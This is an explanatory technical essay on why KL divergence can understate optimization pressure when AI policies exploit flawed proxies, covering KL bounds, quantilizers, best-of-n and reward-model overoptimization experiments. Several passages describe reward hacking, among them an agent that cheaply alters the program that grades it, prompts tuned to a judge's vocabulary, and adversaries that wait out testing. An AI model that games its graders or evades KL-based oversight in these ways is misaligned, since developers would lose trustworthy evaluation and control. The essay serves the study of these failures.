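# Why KL Divergence Understates Optimization Pressure in Adversarial Goodhart

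## Goodhart's law, KL divergence and the claim under examination

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers of AI language models use it during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards outputs that score well. The score is usually an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want. They use the KL divergence between the model before and after this stage to gauge how hard they have optimized against the score. Many also limit this optimization by subtracting a penalty that grows with the divergence. One objection to the practice is that KL divergence understates the optimization pressure when the damage comes from finding and using flaws in the score.

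### Proxies and four ways they fail

Suppose a school authority wants pupils to learn and pays schools by exam results. The exam result is the proxy, U. Learning is the true objective, V, and the difference X = U − V is the error. Before the payments begin, U and V tend to rise and fall together. Once payment depends on U, schools raise U by whatever means work, including some that do not improve V. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when officials use it for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers to such failures in general.

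*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart's law into four variants, following a scheme that Scott Garrabrant published online in 2017.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. The pupils with the highest marks, for example, include many who were lucky on the day. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that if V and X are independent and normally distributed, an extra point of U brings on average Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) of a point of V. This fraction is positive, so under these assumptions noise makes the average gain in V smaller than the gain in the proxy but never turns it into a loss.

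Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limits.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts to raise the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, drilling pupils in exam technique raises their marks but may teach them little else.

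Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent, whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two main forms. In the first, the agent acts on its own initiative, knowing which metric the regulator will use. In their model, the regulator's metric is G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is error, and the agent favours states in which the product of X and its own goal is high. When the regulator later selects states with a high metric, many of them have a large X, and those states tend to serve the agent's goal well. In the second form, the regulator's incentive creates the problem. For example, British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the bounty.

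*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to Garrabrant, objected that "adversarial" seems too broad to be very useful as a category. It added, more tentatively, that the other variants have statistical definitions while this one depends on who is acting. The category is broad enough that a later use of the term drops the second agent altogether. Gao and colleagues say adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action, and here it is the model being optimized. They judged the language models in their experiments too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that the trends they had measured might break down once models became capable of them.

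Most of the evidence on KL concerns a policy that manipulates its own proxy. Researchers train or steer a model against a fixed score and observe what it finds. These results do not automatically carry over to cases in which an independent agent learns the developers' metric and games it. The border between adversarial and extremal Goodhart is also not sharp, because a policy that drifts into a region where the score fails can produce the same output as one that heads there deliberately. In both cases, "exploit" means behaviour that scores high by using the proxy's flaws, without achieving the true objective.

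### What KL divergence measures

Write π for the optimized policy and π0 for the reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The definition, in the form that Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use, is

KL(π‖π0) = average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π0(y) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If π is producing the outputs, KL is also the expected strength of the evidence, per output, that they come from π rather than π0.

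KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Suppose π0 produces a certain output 1% of the time and π produces it half the time, with the probabilities of all other outputs scaled in proportion. KL(π‖π0) is then about 1.61 nats, while KL(π0‖π) is about 0.64. If π produces something to which π0 gives zero probability, KL(π‖π0) is infinite. If π instead stops producing an output that π0 gave half the time, KL(π‖π0) is only 0.69 nats. KL(π‖π0) therefore penalises new behaviour heavily and lost behaviour lightly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) count this in favour of KL as a safety measure in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. However, the penalty for new behaviour rises only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas in the chi-squared divergence it rises with the ratio itself.

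A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, and an AI agent takes many actions in a row. For such sequences the chain rule applies:

The KL divergence of π from π0 over a whole episode equals the expected sum, over steps t, of KL( π(· | history before t) ‖ π0(· | history before t) ).

Each term compares the two policies' next steps given the full preceding history (*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, 2026), and the expectation is taken over histories that π produces. The environment's responses add nothing to the divergence because the environment responds to a given action in the same way under both policies. The rule is exact, but the total does not depend on where in the episode the divergence occurs. A total of 10 nats may mean 0.05 nats on each of 200 tokens or all 10 on one token.

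Implementations do not always follow this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which the score arrives at the end of the response while the penalty is spread over the tokens. Tang and Munos found that several open-source projects compute the penalty's gradient, the signal that changes the model, token by token, and so leave out the effect of an early token on later divergence. Differentiating the simplest KL estimate directly is worse, because the expected gradient is zero and so the penalty does nothing. When a KL penalty fails to help in an experiment, the result may therefore reflect the code as well as KL.

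### The penalized objective

Developers who use KL as a brake train the policy to maximize

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E[U] is the average proxy score under π and β sets the price of divergence in units of score. The form originated in control theory in the 2000s, and Ziegler and colleagues adopted it for language models in 2019, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In practice developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes, so that the penalty works much like a budget.

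The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for U and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Its first term does not depend on π, and its second is largest, at zero, when π = π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the solution as an update of beliefs: the reference policy is the prior and the scores are the evidence.

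The formula, which does not include V, multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If one output scores 2 points higher than another and β is 0.5, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of exp(4), about 55.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a toy model. The reference policy almost always gives a good output, with true value 0 and proxy score 0. With a small probability ε, it gives a bad output, with true value −1 and proxy score γ. If ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the proxy's average error over the reference policy's outputs is only 0.002, and anyone who checked a few hundred samples would probably think the proxy excellent. In the exact solution, bad outputs make up half of all outputs once the KL penalty coefficient β falls to about 0.145. At β = 0.1, they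 make up 96%, at a KL of about 6.4 nats.

Developers add the penalty mainly to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a reward model, a network trained on outputs of the initial model to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the penalty as the most common way to keep the policy where those predictions hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that language quality is also known to be reasonable there. The penalty also keeps the policy's outputs varied. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, and Korbak and colleagues point out that a language model which always gives the same answer would be undesirable even if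 the score were perfect.

The penalty slows learning and limits how much the policy can learn, and some developers now weaken or drop it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, says that removing the penalty is common practice and did not lead to over-optimization. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a penalty whose strength varies by domain, with little or none for mathematics. This evidence mostly concerns scores that a program can compute, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Ackermann and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may exploit a score that comes from a reward model or from another language model acting as judge.

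### The claim and its rival

"Optimization pressure" means how strongly a process pushes the proxy up, and authors measure it differently. Dandapanthula and colleagues use the term for the weight on the score relative to the KL penalty (their β is the inverse of the one above), and so does *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) ties it to how aggressively a system searches against its evaluator. KL divergence measures a third quantity, how far the policy has moved. The claim that KL understates pressure in adversarial cases has three parts.

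The same KL can accompany very different amounts of damage. Gao and colleagues noted that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the score, which raises KL without affecting U or V, and that a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a case of large KL without harm. After a reward model was made more cautious, a policy trained on it with no KL penalty moved far from the reference and performed well.

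Stronger search finds worse behaviour within the same KL budget. Training samples some responses, scores them and adjusts the policy, so an exploit that never appears in the samples is hard to reinforce. Two perfect optimizers would reach the same policy, because there is one best policy for a given U, π0 and β, but real training does not check every possible response. The KL budget limits which policies are allowed, and the one training reaches depends on search capability, meaning how well the optimizer finds high-scoring behaviour within that limit. If this is right, a KL level that was safe with a weak optimizer may have been safe because the optimizer was weak.

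A longer planning horizon gives an optimizer more reason to make early changes that add little KL divergence. The planning horizon is the number of future steps of reward that the optimizer counts when choosing an action. Suppose that early in a 1,000-step task, an agent can alter the program that grades it, and the reference policy would do so with probability 0.001. Making the change with certainty adds log 1000, or about 6.9 nats, of KL divergence from the reference policy. The agent can then behave exactly as the reference policy would in the same situation, which adds no further divergence, so the average over the task is about 0.007 nats per step. An optimizer that counts all the future rewards has a reason to make the change, while one that counts only the next few does not.

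The rival view is that a policy close to a trusted one cannot do much that the trusted one would not. Cohen and colleagues summarize this view as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" and explain the reasoning, although they go on to criticize how far developers can rely on it. An outcome that is very rare under the reference policy can become common only at a high KL, so a tight enough constraint keeps it rare, however clever the search and however long the horizon, provided the KL budget covers the whole episode. Cohen and colleagues also argue that a limit on total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtraction, behaves much worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. Yet even with little information,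 some proxy exists with which a sufficiently constrained agent does better than the status quo. This is encouraging about constraints in general, but it does not show that a developer's actual proxy is suitable.

The rival view depends on the reference policy being trustworthy, even in its rare actions. A language model's reference policy is typically a predictive model of human behaviour, and a small KL divergence from that model does not guarantee a small KL divergence from the humans it predicts. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. A trusted person never takes one of them, but an imperfect model of that person gives it a small probability, and the optimized policy copies the model exactly. The KL divergence of the trusted person from the model is then small, and that of the optimized policy from the model is zero, but the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the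 trusted person is infinite.

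## What a KL figure counts and what it leaves out

A small KL divergence can mislead when the reference policy is flawed. It can also mislead when developers have every reason to trust the reference policy, because a harmless change and a disastrous one can produce the same KL divergence.

### The cost of making an event more likely

Let E be an event that may occur in an output, such as a line of code that switches off the tests meant to check it. Suppose E has probability p under the reference policy π0 and probability q under the optimized policy π. An observer who records only whether E happened has less evidence about which policy is at work than one who reads the whole output. KL divergence is the expected strength of that evidence, so the divergence between the two yes-or-no records cannot exceed the divergence between the policies themselves. Information theorists call this the data-processing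 inequality. In the form that *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) derives, it gives

KL(π‖π0) ≥ q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

The two sides are equal if π changes only how often E happens and keeps π0's relative probabilities within E and outside it. The right-hand side is therefore the smallest KL divergence, in nats, that can change the probability of E from p to q.

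If the reference policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 outputs and the optimized policy produces it every time, the change adds ln(10,000), or about 9.21 nats, to the KL divergence. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, that is only 0.0092 nats per token, so a developer who watches only the per-token average would see almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL instead. In their experiments, most of the KL came from a policy's switch to a new pattern of behaviour, and continuing the pattern added little.

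Averaging over prompts dilutes the KL figure in the same way. If the exploit works on only one prompt in 1,000, and the policy always uses it there, the KL on that prompt is 9.21 nats and the average over all prompts is again about 0.0092. Prompts outside the measured set do not count at all. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that for a small change u in a model's weights, the average KL is about ½·uᵀFu, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the outputs on the training prompts are to each direction of change. The weights can move a long way in directions where F is small without raising the KL much. The training penalty in that work applied to prompts with a safety guardrail, so its small value did not limit how far the rate of unsafe answers could change in plain chat.

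An exploit can also do damage long before it becomes certain. Raising its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds only 0.036 nats of KL divergence, but if each occurrence does 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss per output rises from 0.1 to 10. When a rare exploit's probability rises from p to q, the divergence is roughly q·(ln(q/p) − 1), so expected harm grows in proportion to q, while the exploit's initial rarity affects the divergence only logarithmically. Raising an exploit that starts a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, to the same 1% would add 0.082 nats, a little over twice as much.

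If KL is read as evidence, 0.036 nats per output means that an observer who knows exactly what to look for needs about 83 outputs, on average, to collect 3 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. The expected loss over those outputs is about 830 units.

### Two changes with the same KL

A harmless change of style can also add about 0.036 nats, for example when the share of answers that open with a greeting rises from 50% under the reference policy to 63.4% under the optimized policy. On a chart of KL during training, this change and the exploit would look the same.

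Other measures of distance do separate them. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any one event, here q − p. Chi-squared divergence is the average, under π0, of (π/π0 − 1)², which for a single event is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). The largest probability ratio is the greatest factor by which any output becomes more likely, here q/p. For each measure, the last column of the table gives the highest probability the exploit could reach if a developer set the limit at the greeting's value, along with the resulting expected loss.

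| Measure | Exploit, 0.0001 to 0.01 | Greeting, 0.5 to 0.634 | Exploit under a limit that just allows the greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.036 | 0.036 | 1.0% (loss 10) |
| Total variation | 0.0099 | 0.134 | 13.4% (loss 134) |
| Chi-squared | 0.98 | 0.072 | 0.28% (loss 2.8) |
| Largest ratio | 100 | 1.27 | 0.013% (loss 0.13) |

Total variation wrongly ranks the greeting above the exploit because it measures only how much probability moves, and the greeting moves over thirteen times as much. Chi-squared and the largest ratio rank the two changes correctly because both compare the new probability with the old one. KL is about half of chi-squared when relative changes are small, as with the greeting. For the exploit, chi-squared is 27 times KL, and the gap widens as the exploit becomes rarer.

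All four measures depend only on the two sets of probabilities and not on the true objective V, so none of them, including chi-squared and the ratio, measures harm. Suppose that the choice at 50% was a tone of false confidence instead of a greeting, that this tone causes users a loss of 100 units each time, and that the rare event was an odd but harmless turn of phrase. The numbers in the two middle columns stay the same. But the change of tone now adds 13.4 units of expected loss and the odd phrase adds none, so total variation ranks the two changes correctly and chi-squared does not. Chi-squared and the ratio work well when the harmful behaviours are ones that the reference policy rarely shows. This is an assumption about the reference policy, and it is reasonable when developers have already tested that policy, since they would probably have noticed frequent harm.

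*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also concludes that distance alone cannot rank optimization methods by how vulnerable they are, whether they retrain a language model, select among its outputs, or rewrite its instructions. A method that can move further from its starting point may encounter larger errors in the score, or it may move in directions where the score stays accurate. A small change may concentrate probability on a nearby exploit. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt that had picked up an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change. By contrast, if the proxy equals the true objective plus a constant, it ranks every output correctly, so optimizing the proxy also optimizes the true objective, however far the policy moves.

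A bound on harm needs some information about how harm is distributed under the reference policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) lists two standard inequalities of this kind. Write L for the harm done by an output. The chi-squared version is

E_π[L] ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(E_π0[L²]).

In the example, the average of L² under the reference policy is 100, so a chi-squared divergence of 0.98 limits the expected loss to about 14, against an actual 10. The KL version holds for any function F of the output:

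E_π[F] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + ln E_π0[exp(F)].

Applying this to harm means setting F to a multiple of L, which requires the average of an exponential of the harm to be finite under π0. This requirement is much stronger than a finite average of L², and it fails for heavy-tailed error, the case that *Catastrophic Goodhart* relies on. The chi-squared version is much of the reason for interest in chi-squared divergence as a guard against reward hacking, the subject of *Correlated Proxies* (2024).

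### Capping the ratio

If the danger is that rare behaviour becomes common, a direct remedy is to limit how many times more likely any action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Her quantilizer ranks actions by proxy score, keeps the top-scoring actions that make up a set fraction of the reference policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their probabilities under that policy. If it keeps the top 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as before. The expected value of any non-negative cost is then at most 100 times its value under the reference policy, even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is.

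In the running example, such a quantilizer has an expected loss of at most 10. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, because every action it keeps becomes exactly 100 times as likely. A policy that only has to stay within 4.6 nats of the reference policy can raise the probability of the exploit to about 57%, for an expected loss of 574. That is about 57 times the quantilizer's worst case, at the same KL divergence.

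Taylor also proved that no other rule does better in this respect. This is because if a rule makes some action more than 100 times as likely, all of the hidden cost might fall on that action, and the expected cost would then rise more than a hundredfold. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result and notes that it applies when the proxy may overestimate an action's value without limit but can underestimate it only up to a known amount. If the error can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee.

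Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, with human demonstrations as the reference and a deliberately poor proxy for each task. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and another was the score in a pinball game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the proxy in all three tasks and achieved less of the true objective than the quantilizers did. The results were weaker against imitation. Keeping the top 1% of demonstrations helped substantially on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The guarantee limits damage but does not ensure better performance, and small sets of demonstrations add errors.

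A quantilizer that can cause a hundred times the reference policy's expected harm is tolerable only if that harm is small. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, where the caps multiply. An agent that keeps the top eighth of its options in each of two separate decisions can make a particular pair of choices 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely. For a language model, a cap of 1.01 on the ratio for each token permits a ratio of about 21,000 for a 1,000-token response, so the limit has to cover the whole episode, as with KL.

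A softer version of the cap says that, for any factor γ, the probability of E under the optimized policy is at most γ times its probability under the reference policy, plus a remainder. The remainder is the total amount by which the optimized policy's probabilities exceed γ times the reference policy's. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) proves this with the same data-processing step that gives the KL needed to raise an event's probability. A developer could then let a few outcomes exceed the cap if they carried little probability in total. The remainder would still have to be tiny when each event does a lot of harm. If an event causes 1,000 units of harm, a remainder of 0.01 could add 10 units of expected loss.

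### What a KL limit guarantees

The KL inequality above gives a limit on any single event. Let F equal ln(1 + 1/p) when E happens and zero otherwise. The average of exp(F) under the reference policy is then p·(1 + 1/p) + (1 − p), which is exactly 2. The inequality becomes

π(E) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1 + 1/π0(E)).

Mathematical physicists use bounds of this kind to control unlikely configurations of large particle systems, and *Hyperbolic scaling limit of non-equilibrium fluctuations for a weakly anharmonic chain* (2019) proves a nearly identical one. The main mathematical argument for KL is that the bound holds for every policy within the KL budget.

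How much protection the bound gives depends on the event's base probability and the KL budget. Suppose the base probability is one in a billion. At a KL of 10 nats, the bound keeps the event's probability below about 0.52, and a policy that uses its whole KL budget on the event can reach that figure. Ten nats is a realistic amount. OpenAI reported in a 2022 post on Goodhart's law that, in tasks such as summarization, its reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. To hold the event to 1%, the budget would have to be about 0.15 nats for the whole episode. Alternatively, with a budget of 10 nats, the base probability would have to be below about one in 10^437.

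For small budgets, the ln 2 term in the bound dominates, and other forms are more useful. *Upper bounds on the one-arm exponent for dependent percolation models* (2021) includes a variant of Pinsker's inequality, the standard inequality relating KL to total variation, that is sharper for rare events. It implies that an event with probability p under the reference policy has probability at most 2·(KL + p) under the new policy. So if the reference policy almost never does something, a policy within 0.001 nats of it does that thing at most about 0.2% of the time. This guarantee is strong and requires no knowledge of the exploit, but few developers could train a useful model within 0.001 nats.

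If the reference policy gives an event zero probability, so does every policy at a finite KL divergence from it. A limit on total variation doesn't guarantee this. Under a limit of 0.01, up to 1 in 100 of a policy's outputs can be something the reference policy never produces. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy has the highest expected proxy score within some total variation distance of the reference policy, every action it takes more often than the reference policy does is optimal according to the proxy. Total variation counts each unit of moved probability equally, wherever it goes, so a policy maximises its score by taking probability from low-scoring behaviour and putting all of it on the highest-scoring behaviour. If that behaviour is an exploit, it receives all the added probability. The result holds even if the reference policy imitates a trusted person perfectly.

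KL is a better safety constraint than total variation, but its guarantee about impossible events is less useful for language models than it sounds. As Wahi points out, a standard language model gives positive probability to every token sequence its decoding rules allow. Developers can make a behaviour strictly impossible only by blocking it explicitly, which requires them to have thought of it.

A KL penalty has another advantage over a KL budget when the score is bounded, because it caps how much more likely any output can become, as a quantilizer does. If the score always lies between 0 and 1, the constant Z in the exact solution, π0·exp(U/β)/Z, is at least 1, so no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. *SAGE* (2026) proves a related theorem for tasks in which only a rare set of outputs earns any reward. If that set has probability p under the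 reference policy, the total variation distance between the exact solution and the reference policy is at most (exp(R/β) − 1)·p, where R is the largest possible reward. *SAGE* treats this as an obstacle to learning, because rare successes have little influence on the policy, but the same obstacle applies to rare exploits.

The protection is sensitive to β. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of one in a billion and earns a score of 1, while everything else scores 0. The exact solution produces the exploit about 0.002% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 33% of the time at β = 0.05. Developers who adjust β during training to reach a target KL do not fix this cap in advance, and may loosen it greatly without meaning to.

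### Improbable results and the effort of finding them

OpenAI's post describes KL as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". This has an exact meaning when someone draws outputs from the reference policy until one falls in a chosen set, and keeps that one. The KL divergence is then −ln of the set's probability under the reference policy, so it measures how unlikely such a result would have been without selection.

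An older form of the idea appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which ranks outcomes by preference. It takes the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and converts that fraction to bits by taking minus its base-2 logarithm. Reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. An exploit that scores higher than anything else and has a base probability of 0.0001 is worth 13.3 bits, or 9.21 nats.

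The bits and the KL agree for that exploit, but they generally differ because KL does not depend on how the proxy ranks outputs. Suppose a policy always gives one particular response with a middling proxy score, which the reference policy gives once in 10,000 outputs. Its KL is 9.21 nats, but it has achieved only one bit of optimization on the proxy, since half of the reference policy's outputs score at least as well.

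Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure leaves out how the process found its result. One pointed out that it doesn't include the number of trials. Another compared a search that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many. The two end points may be equally improbable, although the search among many peaks seems more powerful. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which the measure was not meant to capture, and that effort depends on who is searching, since a problem that defeats one mind may be trivial for another. A later commenter made a distinction that also applies to the dispute over KL, describing power as what one can observe from the results, regardless of how the search works, and effort, "which we sometimes call pressure", as dependent on the particular searcher and the resources it uses.

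*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, formalizes Yudkowsky's measure. It replaces the count of possible outcomes with a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. If a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy by itself, a robot that tidies it has achieved 11 bits. In KL penalties, the reference policy plays this role. The measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Reaching the second-best of three outcomes earns the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The post considers ways to include the size of the utilities, but none of them works. One candidate measures each outcome against the worst possible one, so adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make the result arbitrarily small. Another doubles the number of bits when the utility scale is doubled, even though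 the agent's preferences stay the same. The two-change example has the same problem, since a probability alone doesn't show how much is at stake.

In the comments, a critic of the measure imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the measure assigns vastly more optimization power to the first. The critic added that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so much of the measured power may come from the surroundings, and that choosing the right default distribution is most of the problem. A defender replied that one can settle the default by experiment, comparing the same messy room with and without the robot. Developers who measure KL can choose a default more easily because the reference policy is a model they can run. But the two-button problem remains, because an exploit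 that the reference policy hardly ever uses may take a single obvious step for an optimizer that knows how the score works.

KL does track effort for optimizers that search blindly, such as best-of-n sampling. The KL of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws for each answer. A blind sampler needs 10,000 draws for a 63% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 exploit at least once, and a billion draws for the same chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion exploit. If every optimizer worked like this, a high KL would mean a long search, and rare exploits would be hard to find because they would take so many draws.

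With other optimizers, KL may not reflect the number of attempts. An optimizer that can read the scoring program or learn from partial successes may find the same exploit in a few tries. If it then produces the exploit every time, its KL is at least 9.21 nats, the same minimum as after 10,000 random draws. KL describes only the final policy, and both searches could end in the same one. Wahi therefore separates the behaviour a method can represent within its budget, which is all that a KL budget limits, from the behaviour a particular search will find.

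Best-of-n sampling also illustrates why Gao and colleagues advised against using KL to compare methods. Best-of-100 has a KL of about 3.6 nats. If the one-in-10,000 exploit outscores everything else, best-of-100 returns it about 1% of the time, which is the chance that it appears among 100 draws. A policy that changed only the frequency of the exploit would return it equally often with a KL of only 0.036 nats. The rest of the best-of-100 figure comes from preferring ordinary high-scoring outputs to ordinary low-scoring ones, which may be just what the developer wanted. In its post, OpenAI warns that "not all nats are equal" and notes that best-of-n improves the score more per nat than reinforcement learning at low KL, but needs far more computation at high KL.

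### When other agents adapt

All of this arithmetic concerns a policy that changes while its environment stays the same. In adversarial Goodhart as Manheim and Garrabrant originally described it, the selection rule is often fixed and other agents adapt to it.

Suppose a software project uses an AI model to decide which contributions from strangers to accept. The developers have tested the model carefully and do not train it further. At first, one contribution in 10,000 contains malicious code that the model would accept. Then some contributors work out what the model checks for, and the proportion rises to one in 100. If each of these malicious contributions does 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss per contribution rises from 0.1 to 10, the same increase as when a policy learned an exploit at a KL divergence of 0.036 nats. Here, the model's KL divergence from its reference policy is zero,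 because it still responds to every contribution as it did before.

The environment drops out of the chain-rule sum on the assumption that it responds the same way under both policies, so the sum has no term for contributors who change their behaviour. One could measure how far contributors have moved from their earlier behaviour, and this divergence would be positive. But a KL penalty on the model does not control that divergence, and the project cannot penalise outside contributors.

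A selection rule with a positive KL has the same weakness. Suppose the project picks the highest-scoring of every 100 contributions, and malicious ones outscore all others. The project picks a malicious contribution about 1% of the time when one in 10,000 is malicious, and about 63% of the time when the rate rises to one in 100. The rule's KL, measured against the pool it selects from, is about 3.6 nats in both cases.

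*Embedded Agency* (2019) connects this with the case where the optimized policy itself manipulates the proxy. It argues that a search through a large and rich enough space is bound to include some adversarial candidates, so an adversary can come from the system's own optimization as well as from outside. It adds that both kinds are hard to catch early, because outside adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over, and internal ones do not appear until the optimization is powerful enough to find them.

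## Experiments on learned reward models

Experiments on how a proxy fails under optimization need a second, better score to compare it with. Most use a learned reward model as the proxy, and many plot the outcome against KL divergence from the reference policy.

### How KL became the horizontal axis

Researchers first used KL in this work as a safeguard, through the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues adopted in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and later as a unit of measurement. Training with a KL penalty already tracks KL, which makes it convenient for comparing runs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the field, says it is common to compare algorithms at a fixed KL distance from the initial model. The choice of KL seems to have owed more to custom than to theory. When a reader asked why Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used KL in their 2022 study, Leo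 Gao replied online, as leogao, that they mostly did so because earlier work had.

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n from the reference policy. The derivation replaces each response's proxy score with its percentile u among the reference policy's responses, so u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability density at u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over winning draws, ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u]. The average of ln u for a winning draw is −1/n, which gives the formula. Best-of-64 therefore has a KL of about 3.2 nats whether the score comes from an excellent reward model or is a fixed random number assigned to each possible response.

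Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for several years, is only an upper bound on the true KL. The percentile argument is valid only if no single response has a noticeable probability. If the reference policy has two equally likely outputs, the true KL can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response. This bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats at n = 60,000 only if δ is under about 1.4 in 100 billion. Unlike short factual answers, long free-form responses will often meet this condition.

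OpenAI's 2022 post explains how to calculate the expected true score of best-of-n for every n up to N from one pool of N responses. The response ranked k-th from the bottom on the proxy has the highest proxy score among n randomly drawn responses with probability C(k−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C counts combinations. The expected true score is the average of the true scores weighted by these probabilities. The post also reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that could browse the web, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because best-of-64 visited many more websites. The KL divergence of best-of-64, 3.2 nats, does not measure that extra browsing.

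### The 2022 experiment

Human judgments are expensive, and tracing a full curve requires many of them, so Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized the policy, a GPT-3 series language model with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using either best-of-n or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The proxy's score corresponds to U and the gold model's score to V.

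With d = √KL, and V measured from the initial policy's average, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: V = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: V = d·(α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the method and the proxy (this β is not the coefficient on divergence in the penalized objective). Both curves rise and then fall, with the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero when KL reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times the KL at the peak for reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under certain regularity conditions such a curve has at most one turning point.

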